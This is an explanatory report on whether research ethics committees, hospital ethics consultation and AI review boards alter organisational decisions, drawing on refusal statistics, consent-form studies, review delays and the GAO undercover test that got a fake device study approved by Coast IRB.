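# Do internal ethics bodies change deployment decisions? Evidence from research, hospitals and AI companies

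## Internal ethics bodies and the decisions they review

An internal ethics body is a committee, board or advisory service that judges whether something its organisation wants to do is ethically acceptable. Universities have them for experiments on people, hospitals for disputes over a patient's treatment, and some companies and public agencies now have them for artificial intelligence (AI). When they object, some can stop a project, while others can only record their disagreement.

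Anyone can check whether an organisation has an internal ethics body, but finding out whether the body changes what the organisation does is much harder, because that requires knowing what the organisation would have done without it.

### Research committees, hospital consultants and AI boards

Research ethics committees have the strongest legal basis. They must approve research on people before it starts, and in the United States they are called institutional review boards (IRBs). In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study at Tuskegee to record the natural course of syphilis, and enrolled hundreds of African American men. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the men with syphilis were not offered it until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. Congress responded two years later with the National Research Act. According to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023),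 an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, the Act required organisations seeking federal health department money for biomedical or behavioural research on people to set up an IRB. The auditors counted about 2,300 IRBs in the United States, most of them at universities.

An IRB needs at least five members, including one from a scientific field, one from outside science, and one with no other tie to the institution, according to the shared federal regulations as published in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Members with a conflicting interest in a project may not take part in reviewing it. In England, about 900 unpaid volunteers serve on 64 committees, according to the Health Research Authority's *Managing REC members recruitment and appointment policy*. More than 280 of them are lay people with no professional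 background in research or care, according to the Authority's *People like you review health and social care research studies*. These committees belong to a national service, not to the hospital or university that will run the study, so they are only loosely "internal".

Clinical ethics consultation is advice from an ethicist or a hospital committee on a disputed decision about one patient's care, such as whether to withdraw life support or who may decide for a patient who cannot. The encyclopedia entry *Ethics Committees and Ethics Consultation* says committee members usually come from medicine, nursing, social work, law, pastoral care and hospital administration. According to Saint Joseph's University's *Hospital Ethics Committees*, hospital committees first appeared in the late 1970s and multiplied after 1992, when the main American hospital accreditor required every hospital it approved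 to have some means of handling ethical concerns. Crico, Sanchini and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of clinical ethics committees*, describe them as much less enforced and harmonised than research committees, with different hospitals carrying out the three jobs of consultation, policy and teaching in quite different ways.

AI review boards are the newest of these bodies and the least documented. An AI review board is a standing body that reviews an organisation's AI projects, products or models for ethical or safety problems. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 practitioners in 2023, and eight of them reported a board at their organisation. Privacy officers, clinicians, lawyers, statisticians and model risk officers sat on these boards in various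 mixtures. In five cases members volunteered; in three the seat came with the job. The boards had little else in common, as the details that Hadley and colleagues collected make plain:

| Sector | What the board reviews | When it works | Power over the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Projects, according to risk | Quarterly | None |
| Technology | Documentation | As needed, before releases | None |
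| Health | Everything | As needed, before releases | Majority vote |
| Health | Documentation | Monthly | Unanimous vote |
| Health | Everything | Monthly, and as needed before releases | Co-chairs decide |
| Health | What developers bring during development | By correspondence | None |
| Finance (two boards) | Everything, in depth according to risk | By correspondence | Approval by consensus |

Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common any of these arrangements is. But they suggest that the name "review board" is a poor guide to a body's powers, since the board at the one technology company in the table read documents but could not stop anything from going ahead.

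### One submission from start to finish

The first stage of review is the trigger, the event that brings a project before the committee. For example, a hospital doctor who wants to test a new drug on patients with kidney disease must seek review in both Britain and the United States. British law requires review of any trial of an investigational medicine, and the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026) extends the requirement to most research that recruits patients through the National Health Service. The United States requires review of research that is federally funded or involves federally regulated products such as drugs.

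A hospital's own ethics service reviews a case when someone asks it to. ASBH's *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants, 3rd ed*, draft standards from the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, allows for questions from patients, relatives, health professionals, administrators and other interested parties. Most hospital policies let a consultation go ahead even if the attending physician objects, according to *A Process and Format for Clinical Ethics Consultation*, though some let that physician veto the request. Among the AI boards, the two finance boards saw every model, whereas one of the health boards saw only what developers chose to bring. A board that relies on developers to bring projects can't influence the ones they don't bring.

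The next step is to sort studies by risk. American rules exempt some research altogether, including anonymous surveys and many studies of publicly available personal information. Certain studies that carry minimal risk, meaning no more than the risks of daily life or a routine medical examination, can go to a single experienced reviewer. Under the federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, that reviewer can approve the study or ask for changes, but only the full board can disapprove it. The kidney trial goes to the full board. British committees send studies without material ethical issues to a small sub-committee. The Health Research Authority reports that several studies booked for this lighter route proved unsuitable and went to full meetings instead, which frustrated the applicants.

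At the meeting, members discuss a file. A British committee needs five members present, including the chair and a lay person. An American board needs more than half its members present, including a nonscientist, and a majority of those present must vote for the study. Neither body normally observes the research before deciding. British committees accept the applicant's information without checking it, and leave the quality of the science to the sponsor and its expert reviewers. They can therefore object only to what the applicant discloses or what an alert member can infer from it. An ethics consultant has more direct access. The consultant reads the medical record, talks to the people in dispute and sets out which options are ethically acceptable.

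An IRB may approve research, require modifications or disapprove it, and must give written reasons for a disapproval. A British committee may give a favourable opinion, a favourable opinion subject to conditions, or an unfavourable opinion. If it needs changes or information before it can approve, it gives a provisional opinion. It has 30 days to give its initial outcome and, if it asked for more information, another 10 days once the information arrives. Hospital ethics consultants make recommendations, which often concern procedure more than substance, such as assessing whether a patient can make decisions, trying to reach a patient's daughter, or calling another family meeting in a week.

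How the institution can respond depends on whether the ethics body's power is binding or advisory. A body with binding power can stop or hold a project until it agrees. In the United States, university officials may block a study that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not, so the dean could not approve the kidney trial if the board rejected it. If the body is advisory, management may proceed against its opinion. Hospital ethics bodies are advisory by design. The American Medical Association's *Ethics committees health care institutions* says that nobody should have to accept a committee's recommendations, though physicians and others who decline them should explain why. The association's *Ethics consultations* (2022) applies the same principle to consultants who work alone. A good reason for keeping committees advisory is that competent patients have the right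 to refuse treatment, and a committee with binding power could take that right away.

The last stage is monitoring. An IRB must review riskier studies at least once a year while they are enrolling and treating people. It can suspend or end its approval if unexpected serious harm occurs, and researchers need its agreement before they change the approved plan, except to remove an immediate hazard. British committees may reconsider a favourable opinion when they receive new information, but they do not supervise the research. Monitoring appears to be a weak point for AI boards, as seven of the 17 practitioners named the continued monitoring of deployed systems as a challenge.

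### What it means to change a decision

An ethics body changes a decision when the organisation does something different from what it would have done with the same project without the review. This difference is the body's influence, which is distinct from the opinion it gives. Only what the organisation did can be observed. What it would have done, the counterfactual, has to be inferred from argument or from comparison with similar projects, and most of the difficulty in judging ethics bodies comes from this.

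An ethics body can change a decision in five ways. The first is refusal, which stops the project. The second is material change, which alters who is exposed to a risk, how large the risk is or what safeguards apply. Rewording a form counts only if it does one of those things. The third is delay, since a product that launches a year late reaches different people in a different market. Review times vary widely. British review of commercially sponsored studies took 29 days in 2025 against a target of 60, according to NHS R&D Forum's *HRA UPDATE* (2026), while one health organisation told Hadley and colleagues that full approval of an algorithm could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. The fourth is withdrawal, when applicants give up after submitting, perhaps because the project is no longer worth doing under the conditions set. The fifth is the anticipatory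 effect, when applicants change or withdraw a project before submission because they expect review. British committees and their staff advise applicants at that stage, so some of their influence may never appear in an opinion.

The official record can mislead about whether a review board changed a decision. Suppose an insurer builds Sift, a program that scores customers' claims for fraud and automatically rejects the suspicious ones. In April the finance department cancels the launch because Sift's running costs would exceed its savings. In May the insurer's review board refuses to let Sift launch because it wrongly flags too many people who write poor English. The board's annual report lists a refusal, but Sift would not have launched even without the board's review.

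Suppose instead that finance never cancelled. The developers know the board will ask who checks the rejections, so in February they remove the automatic rejection and have a claims handler decide every flagged case. They submit in May, and the board approves Sift in one meeting without conditions. The annual report lists an approval with no changes, which makes the review look like a formality, even though expecting it led the developers to change the product more than most conditions would have.

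The February change also shows that "without the review" could mean either without the May meeting or without a board at all. If Sift alone had skipped the May meeting, the developers would still have made their change in February, and the board would seem to have had no effect. Its effect appears only in a comparison with an insurer that has no board, where nobody expects the question. The first comparison is the one needed to decide whether to drop a single meeting, and the second is needed to decide whether to have a board at all. Both have to account for other checks, because the board deserves no credit for the human claims handler if the insurer's lawyers would have insisted on one anyway.

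An ethics body can change a decision without improving it, for example by blocking a safe and useful drug trial.

### Where the comparison with AI companies is weak

Much of the evidence on ethics review comes from research committees, but there are at least four reasons to be cautious about applying it directly to AI.

A research committee's power comes from law. A university that lets a study start without the required approval breaks federal rules, and a dean cannot abolish the requirement. The AI boards that practitioners described get their power mostly from their organisations' own policies, though finance is a partial exception because banks already work under established rules for model risk. Where a board relies on internal policy, its decisions are binding only as long as management leaves that policy alone. Hadley and colleagues note that large technology companies have announced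 responsible AI teams with fanfare and later dismantled them.

What the bodies review also differs. A research protocol states in advance who will take part, what will happen to them and when the study ends. A general-purpose model has no such plan, since its users find purposes for it after release. Several practitioners said that IRBs were unsuited to AI partly because they were not designed for long-term monitoring. That is a little unfair, since riskier studies are reviewed yearly, but those reviews end with the study and do not track how its results are used.

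A research committee also protects people it can identify, at least by a study's entry criteria, and can usually insist on their informed consent. Releasing a model can affect anyone, including people who never use it and have no chance to consent. Under American rules, an IRB weighing a study's risks should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", for example on public policy. Those effects are often the main thing an AI board has to judge, so even a perfect IRB would give little evidence about how well a committee can judge them.

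Company reviewers also have a financial reason to approve a product, because its release earns revenue for the employer that pays them. Of the 17 practitioners, 13 named tension between responsible AI and profit as a challenge, more than named any other. Two, from finance and health care, said their organisations would not compromise on governance even when it was expensive. Universities also gain from research, through grants and reputation, so the difference from companies is one of degree. But the British volunteer who votes against the kidney trial loses nothing by it, and the committee may not charge a fee for the review.

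## How often research ethics committees refuse or alter projects

Research ethics committees seldom permanently refuse a project, but they send most back with questions or required changes. In England, 2,445 applications went to full committee meetings between April 2023 and March 2024, according to the Health Research Authority's annual report. Among studies other than drug trials, 70% received a provisional opinion at first review, meaning they needed changes or more information before approval. The share was 73% a year earlier and 74% the year before that, according to the Authority's *Annual report research ethics committees RECs England* for 2022/23.

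A provisional opinion on a drug trial does not show what the committee thought of it. The applicant gets a single combined answer from the committee and the medicines regulator, so at first review the committee can give only a provisional opinion, however good the trial is. Of 608 drug trials that received a provisional opinion in 2023/24, 574 (94%) later received a favourable opinion and 27 (4%) an unfavourable one. The Health Research Authority's report does not explain what happened to the other seven, or why another of its tables shows 780 drug trials.

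The figures for 2022/23 are less complete. Of 662 drug trials, 458 received a favourable opinion and 30 an unfavourable one, and the other 174 have no stated outcome. Some were probably still waiting, since four of the 106 early-stage trials were waiting for the regulator. The refusal rate was 5% of all the trials, or 6% of those with a known opinion. For 2025, the Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026) gives 3,990 final opinions across the UK, but does not divide them into favourable and unfavourable.

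### Why refusal rates differ

New Zealand's four health and disability ethics committees (HDECs), whose members the health minister appoints, refuse more often. In the year to June 2024, three of them approved 7 of 263 full applications outright (3%) and declined 28 (11%). Central HDEC's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) lists 2 outright approvals and 14 refusals among 96 applications, Southern HDEC's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) lists no outright approvals and 7 refusals among 79, and Northern B HDEC's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) lists 5 outright approvals and 7 refusals among 88. The fourth committee also approved nothing outright, according to Northern HDEC's *Annual Report 2024* (2024).

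This doesn't necessarily mean that New Zealand's committees are stricter. The Central committee's chair points out that when a researcher responds incompletely to a provisional approval, the committee can only decline. A committee that could ask again would refuse fewer projects without being more lenient. Six of the 28 refusals were for insufficient consultation with Māori, a problem researchers can fix before reapplying.

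Some refused projects are approved soon afterwards. In March 2024 the Northern B committee declined a study of patients at a national burn centre, then approved a new application with the same title eight days later. The Southern committee declined a study of a skin cancer app in August 2023 and approved a new application for it in January 2024. The Central committee declined a community screening project for type 2 diabetes in January 2024, and the Southern committee approved it in May. All three went through the lighter, expedited route, so they are not among the 28 refusals above. But they show that a refusal counted in an annual report may only have delayed a project by a week or several months.

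Applicants in England can also appeal a refusal to a second committee. They made 16 appeals in the two years to March 2024. Ten ended in a favourable opinion and three in another refusal, while two applicants had to submit new applications and one was still waiting. Applicants presumably appeal when they think they have a good case, so these results do not mean that most refusals were mistakes.

### Older counts

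Committees seem to have intervened less in their early years. In 1969 Barber and colleagues surveyed 300 American biomedical review boards, interviewing one person at each institution, and found that 34% of the boards had never modified or rejected a project. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, which summarizes research on American boards, contrasts this with a study by Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum of reviews at 61 institutions in 1974–75. The boards there modified or asked for more information about half of the projects, and approved 44% as submitted. Data were missing for the remaining 6%. The comparison is rough, because Barber's team asked about a board's whole history, while Gray's team counted individual projects.

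Later American counts varied by field. Chlebowski (1984) followed 168 new protocols at one teaching hospital's board for a year. The board approved 27.9% without comment and 64.4% with comments, deferred 7.7%, and disapproved none. Cleary (1987) surveyed political science departments, which reported that boards had cleared 159 projects unchanged and 22 after changes, and had refused none. The difference is consistent with boards asking for fewer changes to voter interviews than to drug trials.

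The fullest national data come from France. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees* (Decullier, Lhéritier and Chapuis, 2005) examined the 1994 files of 25 of the country's 48 committees. These committees approved 976 protocols, 31% of them without requesting changes. The rest needed minor or major changes, though the paper gives inconsistent counts of how many were major.

| Setting | Applications | No changes requested | Comments, conditions or questions | Refused |
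|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 US institutions, 1974–75 | Number not given | 44% | 50% | Not given |
| One US teaching hospital, published 1984 | 168 | 28% | 72% | 0 |
| 25 French committees, 1994 | 976, all eventually approved | 31% | 69% | Counted separately |
| Three New Zealand committees, 2023/24 | 263 | 3% | 87% | 11% |

Committees approved a far smaller share of projects without changes in the recent New Zealand figures than in the three older series. The figures come from different countries and different kinds of research, so they do not prove that committees have become more demanding. In all four series, committees refused projects much less often than they asked for changes.

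### Projects that applicants withdraw

Counts of refusals leave out the projects that applicants abandon. Of the 1,143 protocols in the French files, committees rejected 16 in 1994, and applicants withdrew 48 before approval. Review therefore stopped 1.4% of the protocols if it caused none of the withdrawals, and 5.6% if it caused them all. Decullier and colleagues did not report why the applicants withdrew. Some may have withdrawn because they lost their funding, in which case review should not be credited with stopping their projects.

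The board at Chlebowski's hospital disapproved no protocols but deferred 13 because the design was unlikely to answer the research question, lay members doubted that participants had enough protection, or the consent form had major problems. Researchers resubmitted nine, which the board approved, and dropped the other four. The deferrals may therefore have stopped as many as 2.4% of the projects the board saw.

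The three New Zealand reports record no withdrawals by researchers. However, 24 full applications still had only provisional approval when the committees compiled their reports, and some may never have gone further.

### What committees ask researchers to change

Committees ask for changes to consent more than anything else. The French committees gave 1,438 reasons for requiring revisions before approval. The ten most common fall into these groups:

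| Subject of the request | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patient information and consent | 656 | 46% |
| Scientific basis, objectives, sample size and methods | 251 | 17% |
| Legal requirements and insurance | 140 | 10% |
| Eligibility | 116 | 8% |
| Information on treatments and examinations | 48 | 3% |
| All less common reasons | 227 | 16% |

Safety monitoring is not among the ten categories. The least common of these accounts for 2.2% of the total, so safety monitoring was rarer than that if the researchers counted it separately. One New Zealand case suggests what committees may miss as a result. In response to a complaint about a trial of ketamine for depression and anxiety-type disorders that was already under way, the researcher agreed with the Central HDEC that future studies would monitor participants more closely and examine their medical histories more carefully.

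Counting every request equally probably understates the time committees spend on study design. Among French protocols sent back three or more times, legal points fell from fourth to ninth place among the reasons, while requests for methodological and statistical detail rose from eleventh to seventh. A trial too small to detect an effect may need a new plan, which takes longer than supplying a missing insurance certificate.

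Researchers also change protocols for their own reasons. After approval, French investigators amended 416 of the 976 protocols. They cited sample size 156 times and eligibility 143 times, whereas committees had made 71 and 116 requests on those subjects before approval. To measure a committee's effect, the original plan therefore has to be compared with the approved protocol, because the finished study would include many changes the committee never requested.

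Many of the changes that review boards request to consent documents concern wording. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* describes two multicentre studies that researchers submitted to 35 American review boards. Fifteen boards asked for changes to the consent documents and only four for changes to the protocol. Of 65 changes to the consent documents, 23 (35%) concerned readability, syntax, usage or grammar. The boards at the coordinating sites, which reviewed the studies first, made 19 and 15 requests, while no later board made more than 10. The later boards presumably saw documents that the first boards had already improved, so their shorter lists suggest that each repeated review adds less, not that review as a whole adds little.

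An ethics committee can request both trivial and serious changes to the same project. In one set of minutes from New Zealand's Health and Disability Ethics Committees, a committee told researchers to replace a signature box with a tick box on the form for younger children, and to define or remove the word "incineration" on the form for older ones. It also told them to correct a statement that participants' data would be anonymous, because someone might still be able to identify them. The tick box does not change the research. Correcting the statement about anonymity leaves the privacy risk the same, but a family that learns of the risk may decide not to take part. A change in wording is therefore material when it can alter who is exposed to a risk.

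The chair of the Northern B HDEC describes several of these more serious requests. The committee insists that information sheets separate the research from the patient's ordinary care, describe the risks accurately, don't overstate the benefits, and don't call an experimental product a "treatment". A patient who believes that a trial drug is an established treatment is not really agreeing to an experiment.

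### Consent forms before and after review

Gray and colleagues compared original consent forms with the versions that committees had modified and found no significant difference in average readability or completeness, according to the National Academies. This counts heavily against the value of the changes committees request, because they change consent forms more often than any other document. But some forms may have improved while others got worse, and a readability score would not show whether a committee had removed an exaggerated claim about a drug's benefits.

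More recent work shows that approved forms remain hard to read, though it does not make the same comparison for ethics committees. *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects* reports on an American network of hospitals where several boards had commented that consent forms needed to be easy to read. The sites' forms still averaged a US school reading grade of 9.7, against a recommended 8, and the hardest reached 12.1. In *Applying a Digital Health Checklist and Readability Tools to Improve Informed Consent*, researchers rewrote one form that a board had already approved, cutting it from 2,464 words to 679 and lowering its reading grade from 12.6 to 9.2. That form could evidently still be much improved after approval, though one form proves little about the average.

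Part of the difficulty may be that reviewers find it easier to add an explanation than to remove one. *How to make study documents clear and relevant* (2021) compared 99 research documents before and after review by patients, who had no power to approve or refuse the studies. On average, the number of jargon words per document fell from 1.68 to 0.98, but the documents grew by 154 words. The average reading grade did not change significantly, though 58 documents became harder to read, 29 became easier and 12 stayed the same. Since patients trying to make documents clearer often made them harder to read, it is less surprising that committees do too.

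Local edits also cause problems in studies with many sites. Since 2018 the US National Institutes of Health has required a single board to review the collaborative studies it supports. But *Consent Builder* notes that some sites still do their own full review, and that their edits make the consent forms inconsistent with one another.

The written form is the only part of the consent process that American boards assess, according to *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*. That may explain why so many of their requests concern the form, even if a conversation with a nurse affects the patient's understanding more. Committees might do better to look at how researchers explain a study in person, but they have no way of doing so.

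### The cost of delay

Approval takes longer when the committee asks for changes. In France, the median protocol took 16 days from submission to approval if the committee asked for nothing, 27 if it asked for minor changes, and 48 if it asked for major ones. The 48 days include the time researchers took to reply, and the protocols that needed major changes may have been more complicated anyway, so the committee did not cause all of the extra 32 days. Decullier and colleagues estimated that the committee spent 10.5 hours of administrative and expert time on a new protocol and another 7.75 on each major revision.

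The effect of a delay depends on the study. If a new treatment would prevent 100 deaths a year, and a 32-day delay in starting its trial postpones its use by 32 days, about nine more people die. If the treatment is harmful, the same delay protects people from it for about a month. A committee cannot know in advance which case it faces, but it can at least avoid delaying trials to correct grammar.

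Official review times can understate the wait. In New Zealand, the Central committee's average of 23 days for full applications excludes the time researchers take to answer questions, and they have up to 90 days to do so. In Britain, the median ethics review in 2025 took about four weeks, but the wider approval needed to run a study in the health service in England and Wales took 73 days for commercially sponsored studies and 70 for others. That approval also covers governance and legal checks, so ethics review accounts for only part of the wait. Since April 2026, the Health Research Authority has been changing its reports on drug trials to reflect the time sponsors experience, and has warned that the total may look longer as a result.

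Review can be faster in an emergency. Researchers at Oxford applied on 24 June 2026 to test a vaccine against a new variant of Ebola. A London committee met five days later and gave its final opinion on 13 July, according to the Health Research Authority (2026).

### Rubber-stamping or negotiation

A low refusal rate could mean that committees approve whatever they receive. It could also mean that they influence projects without refusing them, because applicants fix problems when the committee raises them or before they apply.

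Research ethics committees do not simply rubber-stamp applications. The three in New Zealand approved only 3% outright. But committees may change the paperwork and leave the research much as it was. Gray's finding on consent forms supports this criticism, as does the share of requests that concern grammar. A US government advisory committee later re-examined 125 studies, most of them involving radiation, that federal agencies had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993. Its reviewers gave 14% of them one of the two worst ratings on a five-point scale of ethical concern, according to the National Academies. The faults included consent forms that suggested patients might benefit from experimental drugs when this was highly unlikely. Committees work on consent forms more than anything else, so these faults should have been among the easiest to catch.

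Requests also varied between projects, which suggests that committees respond to the research itself. French committees questioned eligibility more often in studies at specialised units for early drug trials, where choosing the wrong volunteer can be dangerous. They also questioned the scientific basis more often when the investigator held a junior or non-academic post. Less experienced researchers may write weaker protocols, or committees may defer to professors.

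Most of the people involved believe that review works. In Gray's study, between 96% and 99% of board members and researchers agreed that review had protected participants at least to some extent. The researchers' agreement is stronger evidence than the members', because researchers bear the burden of review and have less reason to overstate its benefits. But they can't observe what their projects would have looked like without a board.

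There is little direct evidence on whether applicants change their projects in anticipation of ethics review. A change in England came close to testing this. In 2023 the Health Research Authority published quality standards for the information that studies give participants. Compliance became compulsory on 1 December, and staff now check documents against the standards before a committee sees them. The share of provisional opinions fell from 73% to 70% in the year to March 2024, which is consistent with applicants fixing problems earlier. But the standards were compulsory for only the last four months of that year, and the share had already fallen by one percentage point the year before.

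Final opinions from UK research ethics committees fell from 5,276 in 2018 to 3,869 in 2024, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review* (2026). The Authority attributes the fall to a shift towards fewer, larger studies and to changes in how students do research in the health service, so it is weak evidence that review deters people from applying.

The high rate of requests limits how much anticipation can explain, because committees would have little left to ask for if applicants had predicted what they want and acted on it. The chair of the Southern HDEC complains that many researchers still do not know about the templates that would help them apply. Anticipation may still be strong where it matters most, in keeping people from proposing clearly unacceptable studies. Nobody would expect an application today to propose leaving syphilis untreated, but funders,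 journals and the courts would also object to such a study, so the committee would not be the only deterrent.

The most useful data for separating these explanations would be pairs of protocols, each with the version the researcher first submitted and the version the committee approved. Judges who did not know which was which could mark every difference in risk, eligibility and safeguards. If committees only tidy paperwork, the judges would find few such differences and would rate the approved versions as no safer. Committees already hold both versions, so the comparison would need little more than permission and the judges' time. Committees could also ask all researchers who withdraw an application why they did so, and record whether they decided before or after the committee's questions.

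Measuring how the expectation of review affects applications requires comparing applicants who expect different amounts of it. In 2024 England changed its screening so that more studies went to a small sub-committee instead of a full meeting. Researchers could compare the first drafts and approved versions of similar studies from before and after the change. If first drafts became less careful once applicants expected lighter review, that would suggest that expecting a full meeting had improved them. This comparison would not show the effect of having no committee at all. The closest comparison for that is between American studies just inside and just outside the exempt categories, provided that researchers have not designed their studies to qualify for exemption.

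None of these comparisons would reveal a danger that both the researcher and the committee had overlooked. Measuring how often that happens requires giving committees protocols with known flaws.

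## Whether committees detect serious flaws

Research ethics committees sometimes approve studies with serious flaws, including flaws that are obvious from the study's file, but nobody has a good estimate of how often. The most direct evidence comes from two American tests, in which testers wrote flawed proposals and sent them to review boards.

### The undercover test of Coast IRB

In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tried to get approval for a risky medical study that did not exist. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes the operation step by step.

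The investigators invented a medical device company, with a mailbox as its address, and a review board. They registered the board with the Department of Health and Human Services and named it in the company's application for an "assurance", an organisation's formal promise to follow the federal rules on research on people. The department approved the application, so the company could display a genuine assurance number on its website. The false details included a person called April Phuls and a town called Chetesville, Arizona, according to *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's record of a March 2009 hearing.

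The company's product was Adhesiabloc, a gel that would supposedly stop tissues sticking together after abdominal surgery. It resembled several products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists as examples of significant-risk devices. The protocol called for a litre of gel in the patient's abdomen but left 97.5% of its contents unidentified. It mentioned animal tests without giving the results, and it required the surgeon to leave the room while someone else applied the gel. The investigators also forged a CV and a Virginia medical licence for the lead researcher.

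They sent the protocol to three commercial boards, which review studies for outside companies. Two turned it down. The manager at Fox called it "junk", worried that the gel could cause infection, and did not send it to the board. The Argus board voted unanimously to reject it. The two boards' questions included what had happened to the animals, who would operate and where.

Coast IRB conditionally approved the study at the end of October 2008, asking the company to rewrite the consent form at a fifth-grade reading level. The investigators did so using medical information from the internet, and a week later the board voted 7–0 to approve the study. In its minutes, the board described the gel as "probably very safe".

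Coast had not seen the animal results or confirmed that the company existed. The investigators had told Coast that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale, and nobody checked the FDA's online database, which had no record of the clearance. The researcher's licence dated from 1990, though the state required doctors to renew every two years. The doctor who led the review wondered whether the FDA clearance was real, but told the other members by email that he would recommend approval without it. The chair later told congressional staff that she had relied on his recommendation and had not read the whole protocol. When Congress asked Coast for its documents in February 2009, a team at Coast uncovered the fraud in three or four hours.

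The FDA had already inspected Coast in July 2007 after a complaint, according to the agency's *Warning Letter* (2008). The inspectors found that Coast had let someone with only a high school education carry out an expedited review. But an FDA official told the hearing that they had focused on the complaint and had not examined the board's work more broadly.

After the undercover test, the FDA concluded that Coast had not established that the study's risks were as low as possible or were reasonable given its benefits. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) says the approved consent form also lacked basic elements that the rules require, so the board had missed faults even in the document it had asked the company to revise. Coast agreed to review no new FDA-regulated studies and to enroll no new participants in existing ones. Outsourcing-Pharma's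 *Coast IRB closes doors after GAO sting* (2009) reported that Coast announced later in April that it would close and transfer about 300 active trials to other boards. The FDA said it had no specific knowledge that any of Coast's real studies lacked adequate protection.

### How much the test proves

Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told Congress that the GAO had defrauded an innocent company. He said that federal rules did not require boards to verify licences or clearances, and that no real client had ever deceived Coast in this way. Applied Clinical Trials' *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* (2009), a company press release, adds that Coast had asked for proof of the researcher's licence and received a forgery.

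Part of this defence is fair. Fox and Argus did not question the CV or the licence either, and one of them said the government assurance number had made the company look credible. Kutz also told the hearing that the investigators had given the false FDA clearance to "the one IRB", which was Coast. Its members had more reason than the other boards' members to think the gel was safe, so some of the difference between the boards' decisions may come from the test itself.

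But the forgeries do not explain why Coast failed to ask for the animal results or find out what was in most of the gel. Those gaps would have been just as serious if the company had been real. A toxicology report that Coast commissioned shortly before the hearing found no sound scientific basis for calling the gel's ingredients unsafe at the planned dose. However, the protocol did not identify most of what would go into the patient. The GAO did not check the other boards' medical objections, so nobody knows whether the gel would have hurt anyone, but Coast was wrong to approve it without evidence that it was safe.

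Dueber also asked why the GAO had tested only three boards and not 40 or 50, which is a good objection to any claim about boards in general. The investigators chose these three because their initial paperwork looked less demanding than other boards'. Even if they had chosen at random, one failure in three would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the true failure rate. Kutz acknowledged that he could not say whether the results were isolated cases or part of a wider problem.

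Still, one failure shows that a busy board with five medically trained members could unanimously approve a study that other reviewers thought hopeless. A company needs only one approval. If each board independently had a two-thirds chance of catching a flaw, a company that applied to up to three boards would have a 70% chance of getting the flawed study approved. In 2006 the FDA dropped a proposal to make researchers disclose earlier refusals, after finding little evidence that they shopped around for a lenient board.

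A congressman said Coast's own documents listed 356 protocols over five years, all approved, with a single dissenting vote. Dueber thought these figures came from an audit and did not cover all of Coast's reviews. Even if they were complete, they would be weak evidence of carelessness, because good boards also reject very few protocols. The fake protocol is much better evidence, because the testers knew which flaws a careful reader should have found.

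### Flawed protocols at 22 universities

Goldman and Katz had tested more boards in 1982, and more openly. They sent the same three protocols to 32 review boards at major universities with medical colleges, and 22 reviewed them and recorded their judgements. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. A substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs, according to the National Academies. Most boards objected to the consent forms but did not consistently identify what was wrong with them.

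That last result is a reason not to treat every request for changes as a detected flaw. A board may send back a consent form because it dislikes the wording, without noticing that the form omits a risk, and the researcher may then correct the wording and resubmit the form with the risk still missing.

The chair of one participating board replied that judging scientific design was not part of a board's job. If so, some boards may have noticed the flaws but considered them someone else's responsibility. The question was still open a decade later, when *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards* (Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues, 1993) asked whether boards should evaluate design at all.

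The chair's reply seems too strong. If a study's design cannot answer its question, participants take its risks for nothing. American boards must decide whether the risks are reasonable in relation to the knowledge the study may produce, so they need some view of whether it will produce any. A board can reasonably rely on expert reviewers for that view, as British committees do, but it should check that those reviewers have assessed the design.

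Observers at board meetings have seen a similar concentration on consent. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study in which Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at 10 large medical institutions. The panels requested changes to the consent document in 88% of the reviews. In half of the reviews, they did not compare the risks of the proposed research with its benefits, and in 21% of reviews of research involving more than minimal risk, they did not address ways to reduce it. Members may have considered these questions alone before the meeting, but a member who misjudged a risk is unlikely to find out if nobody mentions it.

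### Approved studies with a second reading

The government committee that re-examined 125 approved studies, the US Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, had two people read the documents for each one. They rated each study's ethical problems from 1 (no concerns) to 5 (serious concerns):

| Rating | Share of protocols |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 34% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 4 or 5 | 14% |

The protocols with the worst problems, those rated 4 or 5, all involved more than minimal risk. The readers criticised misleading consent forms, pressures that could make participation less than voluntary, and the way some studies included people with a limited ability to decide for themselves.

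We can't tell from these ratings what share of flaws the original committees caught, because nobody rated the protocols as first submitted. If 28 of every 100 submissions had deserved a 4 or 5 before review and 14 still did afterward, the committees would have fixed half of the bad ones. If only 15 had deserved those ratings at the start, the committees would have fixed just one. The readers were also judging documents, and may have been stricter than the original reviewers or unaware of explanations researchers gave the committees.

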